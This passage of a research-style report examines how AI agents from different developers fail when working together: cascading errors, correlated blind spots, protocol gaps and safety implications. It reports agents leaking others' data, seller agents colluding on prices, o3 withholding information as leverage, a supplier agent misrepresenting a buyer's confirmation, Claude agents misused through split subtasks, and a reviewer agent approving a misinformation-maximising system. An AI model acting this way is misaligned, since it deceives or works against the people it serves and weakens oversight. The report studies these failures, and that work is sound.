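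Simple scheduling programs show the trade-off more clearly. When every participant's program sent all its costs to one organiser, they scheduled every meeting, with an avoidable cost of only 0.32. A program designed to reveal very little scheduled 49% of meetings. Among the language models, sending more messages didn't reliably reduce the cost.

Even when an agent is careful about what it tells a partner, the partner may pass the information on. In separate runs with same-model teams, agents sometimes told a third agent about another agent's costs or appointments. *CalBench* also assumes that agents report truthfully. If agents rely on each other's descriptions of what is hard to move, one could exaggerate its user's difficulties and leave the other users to rearrange their day.

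## How could a failure spread through agents from different developers?

In the experiments so far, the damage from a failed exchange ended with the test. A pair of agents walked into a wall or a group ordered the wrong dinner, and the researchers started again. Outside a test, other agents may act on the result, including agents from companies that took no part in the exchange.

### One order, three companies

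Suppose a retailer, a supplier and a carrier each use an agent from a different developer. All three agents can read and change the same shipment record on a logistics platform.

The retailer's agent orders 240 units of olive oil, meaning 240 bottles. The supplier sells oil in cases of twelve, so its agent takes a unit to be a case and accepts the order without asking. As in the coffee order, neither agent can see how the other reads the quantity. A required field for the unit of sale would stop the error, and so would a reply that spelled out the order as 240 cases, or 2,880 bottles. Either company could notice the problem, because the retailer knows how much oil it wants and the supplier may know that this shop usually buys 20 cases.

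Next, the supplier's agent writes "240 cases, confirmed by buyer" in the shipment record. The retailer confirmed 240 units, so the entry presents the supplier's interpretation as the retailer's own. The platform could prevent this by keeping the entry provisional until the retailer's agent approves the exact wording. The retailer's agent could also spot the mistake by reading the record, but it has no reason to look because the order seems to have gone through.

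The carrier's agent reads the record and reserves space for four pallets. The carrier is the company least likely to notice a problem, because its agent never saw the original order and 240 cases is an ordinary load. A link to the order would let the agent compare "240 units" with "240 cases", but it would still have to guess whether the difference mattered.

The retailer has a second agent that plans its stock. This agent sees 2,880 bottles due on Thursday, cancels the weekly order from another supplier and cuts the price of oil to make room. The retailer now has both the original order and the shipment record, so a program that compared them could catch the error. A rule that a person must approve any unusually large delivery would also work.

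On Thursday, a shop that needed a third of a pallet receives four pallets. The retailer's log shows an order for 240 units, the supplier's shows an accepted order for 240, and the carrier's shows a delivery that matches the record. Each log is accurate, but none records how the mistake happened. Reid and colleagues warn that tracing a failure becomes difficult when the evidence is split across several agents. They suggest, among other things, logging what each agent inferred from a message as well as the message itself. The supplier's log would then show that its agent took a unit to be a case, which would explain the delivery. But by the time someone checks the log, the other supplier may have sold its oil to someone else.

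### The arithmetic of a chain

Each handoff in such a chain might work nearly every time. If every handoff succeeds with probability r, and the failures are independent, a chain of n handoffs succeeds with probability

P(success) = rⁿ

At 99% reliability, ten handoffs in a row succeed 90% of the time, and fifty succeed 61% of the time.

A check can catch an error before the next agent acts on it. If checks catch a share c of the errors, and someone corrects each one, the chance that a handoff fails drops from 1 − r to (1 − r)(1 − c). The chain then succeeds with probability

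P(success) = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)]ⁿ

| Handoffs at 99% reliability | No checks | Checks catch half of errors | Checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 78% | 95% |

A single check at the end can catch almost as many mistakes as checks along the way. Without those earlier checks, 39% of fifty-step orders would go wrong, and a final check that caught 90% of the faulty orders would miss about 4% of all orders. But it would catch a mistake only after the other agents had acted on it, so someone would have to undo their work.

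Checks also delay good orders. If each check wrongly flags 1% of good handoffs, about 39% of fifty-step orders will be delayed needlessly at least once. A company in a hurry might then switch the checks off.

The formula treats all handoffs as equally important, but they rarely are. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a team in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

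### When agents make the same mistake

The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful if the agents run on the same model. Suppose two agents check an order, and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. If they have identical blind spots, both will miss it 10% of the time, and the second agent adds nothing. In general,

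P(both miss) = m² + k·m(1 − m)

where m is the chance that one agent misses an error and k is the correlation between their misses. With m = 0.1 and k = 0.5, both agents miss 5.5% of errors, more than five times as many as independent checkers would.

Letting the two agents discuss the order may not solve this. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that debate between agents doesn't consistently beat a simple vote, and that communication can make the agents' failures depend on each other.

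Agents from different developers can share the same blind spots, because a developer can build an agent on someone else's model. A retailer, a supplier and a carrier could use three vendors and still end up with three copies of one model. Reid and colleagues call this a model monoculture and list it among the conditions that make cascading errors more likely.

Correlated errors can make a chain more reliable. Suppose one model handles all fifty handoffs and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. If it gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, the chain succeeds 99% of the time, compared with 61% if the errors were independent. Two copies of a model may also be more likely than two different models to read "unit" the same way.

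The danger is that many failures can happen at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of misreading a new order form. If their errors are independent, about ten shops will get it wrong. If all the shops use the same model and it reads the form the same way for each, there is a 99% chance that none gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is ten in both cases, but suppliers can deal with ten wrong orders far more easily than with 1,000.

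In August 2026, Anthropic reported several examples of agents behaving alike. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a game together, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) "mvp-game-loop". The task suggests a name like that, so some overlap isn't surprising. The overlap in a writing exercise is more striking, because the agents received no guidance on what to write about. In several runs, more than one agent called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

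A shared strategy can do more harm than a duplicate name because it can overwhelm a system. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Asking more often makes sense for a single agent if the others don't, but in this experiment the others did too. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

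Unlike the misread order, this failure is easy to see, because whoever runs the queue would notice the flood of requests. They could then limit how often each agent may ask. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, although whether this works would depend on the model and its instructions.

The 2.4 million requests come from one run, so they aren't a typical result. Anthropic also expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because they will have different contexts and presumably won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

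### Can later agents catch the error?

An agent doesn't have to accept what it receives. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains in which two or three agents took turns revising an answer about a subject such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each answer received a score between 0 and 1 for unsupported claims, where lower is better.

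Errors shrank on average in the three-agent chains, where the score fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the last. From one agent to the next, the agents corrected 35% of the claims the researchers tracked, weakened 19% and made 7% worse.

Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and LLaMA third, since their average scores exactly match the averages for those positions. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.26 with LLaMA last to 0.34 with GPT-5.3 last. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.37. This suggests mixed models may catch more errors, but the effect of order makes the comparison hard to interpret.

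The agents also removed some correct information. Factual accuracy fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. If agents revised an order this way, they might remove a correct delivery date along with a mistake.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, found much less correction. They tested six common frameworks for building teams of agents, giving the first agent in each a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. The error eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some where an agent was assigned to review the work.

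The outcome seems to depend on the task, as did the error amplification that Kim and colleagues measured. A model's training covers photosynthesis well, so the model can correct a false claim about it from memory. It can't do the same for where a company keeps its data this month or how many bottles a shop wants, because its training doesn't include those facts. The olive oil order is therefore more like the outdated notice than the questions about photosynthesis.

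How the error arrives also matters. Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's own instructions, which it had good reason to trust. A bare false claim sent as an ordinary message rarely affected the final result, though it did in 47% of runs on one framework's logic and calculation problems. Claims that seemed to come from an authority affected the result far more often. An entry marked "confirmed by buyer" might have a similar effect on the carrier's agent.

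An agent with several sources can compare their reports. Anthropic tested this by having one agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scouts. The scouts followed a script, and one lied at a fixed rate. Their reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable.

The agents chose the right route less often as the scout lied more. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models came closer to the score of an ideal player that knew which reports were false.

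The carrier's agent, however, has only one source for the size of the load, so even a model that is very good at spotting contradictions would find none unless it also had the original order.

### Network shape and the power to stop a message

How quickly an error spreads depends on which agents read each other's messages. In the chains that Xie and colleagues tested, each agent passed its work to the next, and the error advanced one agent at a time. In star-shaped teams, where a central agent directs the others, the error reached every other agent once the central agent adopted it. In a mesh, where agents broadcast to the whole group, it spread almost at once.

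In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 16% of the team in one framework and 10% in the other. A shared shipment record may resemble the central agent, since everyone reads it, but the experiment didn't include one.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from epidemiology. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the error at step t. Then

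sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that an agent with the error passes it on in one step, and δ is the chance that an agent drops an error it has adopted. The first term accounts for agents that keep the error, and the second for agents that newly adopt it.

The fitted value of β, the chance that an agent adopts the error from one neighbour in one step, was 0.92 in experiments with a chain of agents and 0.37 with a mesh. But an agent in a mesh may receive the error from several neighbours. With three, its chance of adopting the error in one step is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, so agents that had adopted the error rarely gave it up.

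The model also predicts that a small error will grow at first if

β·ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, generally rises as agents read more of each other's messages. If four agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 3. With the fitted values for a mesh, the left side is then 1.11, more than 40 times δ. The test doesn't suit a one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero, although an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues themselves say that the rule is not a calibrated predictor of risk.

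To contain errors, researchers placed a checking program between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Claims that match go through, contradictory ones go back to the sender, and uncertain ones may be checked further.

In its strictest setting, the program kept the false claim out of the final result in 94% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens per successful run as self-review. A less strict setting kept the claim out in 89% of runs with 1.7 times as many tokens per successful run as self-review.

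Detecting an error barely helped without the power to stop it. When Xie and colleagues left the checks running but removed the ability to block or return a message, the false claim stayed out of the final result in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no checks. Likewise, a warning from the carrier's agent about an unusual load won't help unless someone can hold the shipment.

Even a program that could block messages might miss the olive oil error, because it compares new claims with confirmed ones, and the shipment record already lists 240 cases as confirmed. Only the retailer can confirm what it meant to order.

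The experiment also measured how much work was based on the error before a correction arrived. Corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, and those at step 6 came after 3.9. This measure was almost certain to rise with time. It shows that later corrections leave more to undo, but not that they fail more often.

Shared files can cause failures even when no agent starts with a false claim. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five same-model agents 20 programming tasks. When agents chose their own tasks, some edited the same file at once and silently erased each other's changes. Others replaced a teammate's finished file or began a task before the one it depended on was done.

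These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose tasks the researchers had assigned in advance. Their median speed was also only 0.88 times that of one agent. Assigning the tasks avoided these conflicts, but the agents then spent more time waiting for the slowest member.

A similar conflict could erase a correction to the olive oil order. Suppose the retailer's agent corrects the quantity while the carrier's agent is updating the delivery date. If the carrier's agent then saves its older copy of the record, the quantity reverts to 240 cases. The platform could prevent this by rejecting any change based on an outdated version.

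### What changes between organisations

Reid and colleagues argue that the failures found within one organisation can also occur between organisations, where new ones can arise too. Companies that work under shared rules may still have different incentives. The supplier earns more from 240 cases than from 20, so even if it is honest, it has less reason to make its agent query large orders. The retailer also can't inspect the supplier's agent, and may not learn how it interprets the word "unit" until a delivery goes wrong.

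Competing agents can also collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

The agents influenced one another through shared state, with no private messages for an overseer to read. Their matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because strong competition can also push sellers to the same price.

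Reid and colleagues note that agents tend to assume requests from other agents are authorised. In an open environment, the carrier's agent might therefore accept a booking from an agent that nobody had allowed to make one. Failures can also affect a whole population of agents instead of following one chain, as when every agent floods the same queue. Agents may act too quickly for people to review their decisions.

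Experiments support several steps in the olive oil case. Agents in these experiments accepted answers they could have checked, overwrote shared files and passed on planted errors. But none of the experiments connected agents built and instructed by separate companies, so the full path from a misread order to a cancelled contract is conjecture.

We also don't know how often such an error would get past fixed order formats, spending limits and staff who might question an order for four pallets of oil. As of mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents deliberately, so there is little experience to base an estimate on.

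### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets offer an older example of separately built systems affecting one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell sharply within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and securities, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to its executive summary, which the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces, the indices were already down more than 4% before they fell another 5–6%.

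An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) valued the sale at over $4 billion. According to the official findings quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program's target was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Under that rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell more. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 9,000 in the next. If other programs buy those contracts and quickly resell them, trading volume rises. The first program then sells even more, although no new buyer wants to keep the contracts.

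CNNMoney (2010) describes much the same sequence. High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the early sales, the program responded to the rising volume with more orders, and buyers became scarce. Chilton adds that traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The seller's program treated trading volume as a sign of demand, much as the carrier's agent treated a confirmed entry as a sign of what the retailer wanted. Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit". The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, so the full explanation took almost five months.

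The flash crash shows that automated systems can amplify each other's actions, but it isn't evidence that an ambiguous word can spread through them, because prices and quantities meant the same thing to every trading program. The comparison is also limited because the market was already under stress from worries about European debt before the sale began.

The crash also took only minutes, while an order for olive oil takes days, so people have more chances to step in. But share prices recovered almost as quickly as they fell, and a shop can't return four pallets or revive a cancelled contract that fast.

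The cause of a failure may be harder to trace when it involves agents than it was with trading programs. The futures and share markets had regulators that could investigate many firms. The retailer, the supplier and the carrier may not share a regulator with that power, and each could refuse to show the others its agent's logs.

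## Will better models, training or shared protocols close the gap?

If agents read an order correctly, they have no misreading to pass on. More capable models might read orders correctly without any special effort from developers. Developers could also train models to work with partners, or agree on common rules for how agents exchange messages.

### More capable models

Sun and colleagues report that the gap shrinks steadily as models become more capable. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than agents working alone, and pairs of the weakest models scored about half as much. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932 across the 32 tasks, so GPT-5's gap was at most 0.068, since no score can exceed 1.

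The trend is probably real, but it may be less steady than it looks, because the chart sorts the models by the size of their gap and would show a steady decline in any case. The weaker models also struggled alone. GPT-4o mini averaged only 0.575 with full information, so its pairs may have struggled partly because the puzzles themselves were hard for it.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether their statistical analysis could predict the gap for a model not included in it. It could roughly predict which tasks would have the largest gaps, but not how large those gaps would be, so a developer with a new model would still have to measure its gap.

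Other experiments seem to contradict the trend. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) found no steady improvement with model size. Its benchmark, ALEM, puts a team of agents in a survival game where they explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. One agent can do the ordinary tasks alone, but the coordination tasks need several. For example, two agents must mine the same block at the same moment, or one must start a job and another must finish it before time runs out.

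On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward on ordinary tasks, the second-highest score of 13 models, but only 4.2% on coordination. Google's much smaller Gemma 4 26B earned 5.9% on ordinary tasks and 9.5% on coordination. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at both, with 13.8% and 17.5%. These scores are low partly because the game is very long. Three of the researchers played one two-hour session as a team and earned 18.9% on coordination.

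Size is a poor measure of capability, though, because a newer small model can be better than an older large one. If we rank the 13 models by their scores on ordinary tasks instead, the order is fairly similar to their order on coordination. The rank correlation is about 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order, and it rises to 0.86 without GPT-5.4. The two rankings may be similar partly because an agent has to survive and gather materials before it can coordinate. Still, the ALEM results mostly match the trend in the puzzles, with GPT-5.4, one of the strongest models, as the clear exception.

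### When capable models don't help

An agent may also understand its partners well and still not help them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model each held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks to complete. Each task needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what, messages were free, and an agent that sent a piece also kept it. The instructions asked every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

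The best strategy is simply to ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out where the models fell short, Yadav and colleagues had software handle either the requests or the replies. If the software makes the requests, a low score suggests that agents don't send what others ask for. If it sends the replies, a low score suggests that agents don't ask for the right pieces or don't submit finished tasks.

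| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

The percentages are shares of the program's 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 did far worse than the weaker o3-mini, although o3 did almost perfectly when software answered its requests. Its private notes suggest that it was bargaining. About 39% of the notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". The notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such reasoning.

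The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to help other agents is weaker. It answered 95% of requests when agents wrote them, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when software wrote them. The software asked every agent that held a missing piece, in every round, so the copies of o3-mini may have received more requests than they could handle.

Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16) between the models' results and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The study shows that a capable model can be a very poor helper, but it can't rule out a fairly strong link between the two measures, because with only eight models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

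When agents earned $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of what a task paid, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of the optimum. Spelling out the best strategy raised o3's output by 83%. GPT-5 mini, which had also seemed unwilling, gained more from the instructions (99%) than from the payment (75%). Perhaps it was willing to help but hadn't worked out that it should simply send whatever others asked for.

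Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, ask how much a model adds to a group of different models:

contribution of model i = score of the whole group − score of the group without i

They tested five groups of models on 12 datasets, with 12 ways of combining the models' work, such as debate or sending each question to the most suitable model. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model group and method type, a model's solo score had no significant link with its contribution, and in the other three the link was weak. None of the three groups of large general-purpose models showed a significant link.

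This result need not conflict with the shrinking gap, because a strong model can add nothing to a group even if it coordinates well. Suppose models A and B both solve the same 90 questions out of 100, while C solves only 60, including five that the others can't. If the group always uses a correct answer when it has one, it solves 95. Removing either A or B leaves the score at 95, because the other solves the same questions, but removing C lowers it to 90. C therefore contributes the most, despite being the weakest model, because it solves questions the others can't.

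The models in each group were also fairly similar in ability, which makes a link harder to detect. And every model received the whole question, whereas in the split puzzles each agent depends on information its partner has.

Most of the conflict therefore comes from different tasks and measures. More capable models probably misunderstand each other less when each has half the information. But a buyer can't infer from a high solo score whether a model will share what it knows or add anything to a group. Such a guess would have been badly wrong for o3 and GPT-5.4.

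### Merging code without sharing it

Newer agents that seem to coordinate better may only have stopped interfering with each other's work. In August 2026, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, while others had set roles or a chief executive that assigned the work, but these differences in organization had little effect.

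An agent that wants to add code opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version. Eighty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and 80 Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs.

If we looked only at merge rates, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would seem to have solved the problem. But if every agent writes its own files and never touches anyone else's, almost everything can merge, and the agents have hardly worked together. Anthropic therefore also measured code sharing. For each file, it takes the proportion that other agents wrote, then averages this over the agent's files, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger proportion itself:

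code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

Here p is the proportion of a file that the agent wrote. An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores 0.25 / 1.5, or about 0.17. An agent that works only on its own files scores 0.

By this measure, the typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files but rarely got the results merged. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, had both a high merge rate and relatively high sharing, although sharing was fairly low for every model.

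Keeping to separate files can work. Human teams often divide code this way, and assigning tasks in advance reduced failures in the programming teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied. But this division fails when two features have to change the same function, as on CooperBench. A merge shows only that the changes fit together as text. The games were poor whichever model built them. They didn't run at a speed that suits people and were hard to understand and learn.

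Sonnet 5's success is hard to explain by capability alone. It did better here than Mythos Preview, but its teams usually did worse than Opus 5's at the clinic and with the shared budget. Its training may have made it more willing to work on shared files, but Anthropic doesn't identify a cause.

### Training with partners

Developers could also train for collaboration directly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends on the model's own answer, but a developer can instead score what the whole group produces.

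The developer also has to choose the training partners. Copies of the model are the easiest choice, but they can develop conventions that nobody else knows. Suppose two agents succeed only if they number the squares of a maze the same way, and there are four ways to do it. A model that trains only with copies of itself can settle on any of the four and succeed every time. It has no reason to prefer the one a stranger would expect, or to mention which one it uses. If another developer's model picked one of the four at random, the two will match only a quarter of the time. A model trained with varied partners would keep failing until it learned to state its convention or ask for its partner's.

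Results from ALEM are consistent with this problem. Tessera and colleagues tested six teams of three different models and compared each team's scores with the average its three models got in teams of their own copies. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although five of the six did better on ordinary tasks. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may communicate or plan differently.

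However, a simpler explanation may be that a task needing all three agents goes only as well as the weakest one allows, which would put a mixed team below the average even if its members understood each other perfectly. The roles also mattered. A team of Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with it as the miner, against a comparison score of 11.9%.

Feng and colleagues trained one model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, alongside three larger models from other developers instead of copies of itself. The larger models stayed unchanged. The group produced several answers to each question, and everything Qwen wrote while the group worked toward an answer received that answer's score. Qwen could therefore earn full reward even when its own answer was wrong, as long as the group's answer was right.

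Ideally, the reward would reflect only what Qwen added, which seems to require running the group without it as well. Feng and colleagues show that this extra run is unnecessary. Their method compares each attempt with the average for the same question. If R is an attempt's score and b is what the partners would have scored alone, then

(R − b) − average(R − b) = R − average(R)

because b is the same for every attempt. If the group is right in three of four attempts, the average is 0.75. The successful attempts then count as +0.25 and the failure as −0.75, whatever the partners could have done alone. (The method also rescales these values, which doesn't affect the argument.)

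The table shows the group's average score on eight tasks, including science questions, cultural knowledge and drug design. In LLM-Blender, a program ranks the models' answers and a model merges the best ones. In the debate, the models revise their answers after reading one another's. SLM-MUX runs several models in parallel and derives a final answer from their outputs.

| Qwen's training | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX |
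|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | 0.574 | 0.592 |
| None, but told how the group works | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.606 |
| Rewarded for its own answer (DAPO) | 0.588 | 0.603 | 0.610 |
| Rewarded for the group's answer | 0.620 | 0.614 | 0.646 |

Rewarding the group's answer worked best on average with all three methods. Based on the averages in the table, the improvement appears to be a little over twice that of the strongest alternative, though Feng and colleagues describe it as close to three times. Rewarding Qwen for its own answer sometimes lowered the group's score. On one set of multilingual questions, Qwen's solo score rose by 6.2 percentage points while the SLM-MUX group's score fell by 3.6.

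The training also carried over to unfamiliar tasks and ways of combining answers. On a set of olympiad problems that Qwen hadn't trained on, the group's score rose by 7.5 points, while the two versions trained for solo answers each lowered it by at least 20 points.

These results don't show that training closes the collaboration gap. Every model could again see the whole question, so none had to get information from its partners. Qwen's solo score also rose by 5.3 points on average, so part of the group's improvement may come from having a better member. Feng and colleagues also used stronger partners (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8), but they trained Qwen again with those models, so the result doesn't show how Qwen would do with partners it hadn't trained with. Testing it with such partners would reveal whether it had learned a convention that works only with the models it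 trained with.

Developers have good reasons to train agents together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that parallel agents are too useful to ignore. In an internal Anthropic test, a team of Claude agents did 90.2% better than a single agent on research tasks, but used 3.75 times as many tokens. At the time, Anthropic coordinated the team with detailed prompts that set the agents' roles and how many to start.

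Epoch AI expects training to replace such prompts, just as training made the old advice to tell a model to "think step by step" largely unnecessary. In August 2025, it thought major developers might well announce, within a year or two, models trained to coordinate. But its forecast is mainly about agents that share a developer or user. It is much less certain about the future of agents from different developers with competing interests.

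A company that sells teams of its own agents benefits directly when those agents work well together. It has less reason to pay for training with a competitor's model, though Feng and colleagues show that such training is technically possible even when a model is available only as an online service. Training may therefore improve a developer's own teams well before it helps a retailer's agent understand a supplier's agent.

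### What agent protocols leave open

For agents from different developers, a shared protocol may be easier to arrange than shared training. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, standardises how an agent connects to tools and data. A warehouse database, for example, can provide a list of tools that describes each one and the fields a request must contain. An agent that supports MCP can read the list and use the tools without custom code for that database.

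Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. Other agents can read the card, send the agent a task in a standard format and follow the task's status, such as "working", "input required" or "completed". The agents don't have to reveal their private instructions or internal reasoning.

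In June 2025, Google gave its A2A protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Anthropic gave its own protocol, MCP, to a new fund under the same foundation that December. The transfers make both protocols easier for competitors to adopt, but the protocols still cover only part of what agents need to agree on.

With A2A, the retailer's agent could find the supplier's agent and send it a valid order for 240 units. The protocol would transmit the number correctly, but it doesn't define what a unit is. The supplier's agent could mark the task "input required" and request clarification, but only if it detected the ambiguity. Standard unit codes, long used in electronic purchase orders, would remove the ambiguity if both companies agreed to use them.

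The protocols also don't specify exactly what an agent has promised. A status of "completed" might mean that the supplier has reserved the oil or only that it has recorded the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses part of this problem with signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. But a signed order for 240 units would still leave the unit unclear. In CooperBench, agents also broke promises that had reached their partners without trouble.

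Shared protocols also leave priorities open. If two patients' agents request the last appointment, both requests can be valid, and the clinic still has to decide whose need is more urgent.

Being able to exchange messages matters. On ALEM's hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when Tessera and colleagues removed communication. But when Yadav and colleagues let ten copies of o3 message each other freely and gave them a complete directory of who held what, the agents still completed only 17% of the tasks they could have.

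## When does unreliable collaboration become a safety problem?

None of these remedies closes the gap completely, so developers will release some agents that work well alone and badly together. Many of the resulting failures will be a nuisance, like the wrong dinner. The argument that the gap is also a safety problem has five premises:

1. Developers decide whether to release an agent largely on the basis of tests in which it works alone.
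2. An agent's solo score doesn't show how well it will work with others.
3. The agents it works with change after its release.
4. Some safeguards depend on one agent informing or checking another.
5. Some joint failures are costly or impossible to undo.

If all five are true, an agent can pass its tests and still cause serious harm when it works with partners. The argument doesn't show how often this would happen.

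### Testing the premises

The public evidence mostly supports the claim about solo tests. System cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests, rarely cover groups of agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson names only two exceptions: a set of basic tests in the Claude Opus 5 card, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money. OpenAI also writes that its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings. However, developers may run tests that they don't publish, and at least one, Anthropic, does experiment with groups of agents.

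Solo scores partly predict joint performance, since stronger models usually lose less in pairs. But o3 did very badly in a group, even though it could do its own part of the work almost perfectly. This one large exception is enough to show that a good solo score can't rule out a bad joint result, and the safety argument depends only on that claim.

The same problem affects tests of whether an agent is safe. Anderson argues that a group may lack a safety property that every member has. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to split a spying campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, which other Claude agents carried out. A test of whether each agent refuses harmful requests could miss this kind of misuse, because those agents never received an obviously harmful request.

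Even a good joint test covers only the agents that took part in it. In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this extra training failed in only two. The result shows that a change to one agent can ruin a combination that used to work, but it doesn't measure how often real partners would fail, because the researchers chose rules that clash.

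Developers can't test every combination in advance. With 20 models in use, there are 210 possible pairs, including each model paired with a copy of itself, and an update to one model changes 20 of those pairs.

The evidence that safeguards depend on communication is stronger. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents on group orders and bookings, where a safety-related request protected someone only if the agent that placed the order knew of it and acted on it. Separate agents honoured these requests less often than a coordinator did.

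Higher stakes didn't make Opus 5 agents more careful with facts. Before the order or booking, they made unsupported claims about someone in 44% of the runs with a safety-related request, compared with 41% of all runs. Sonnet 5 agents did so in 32% of the runs with a safety-related request and 39% of all runs.

Agents can also be poor at checking each other's work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked software teams of agents to build a system that recommends news articles. In one run, an agent found a way to maximise misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced system but approved the proposal without mentioning the difference. Reviewers in these teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own.

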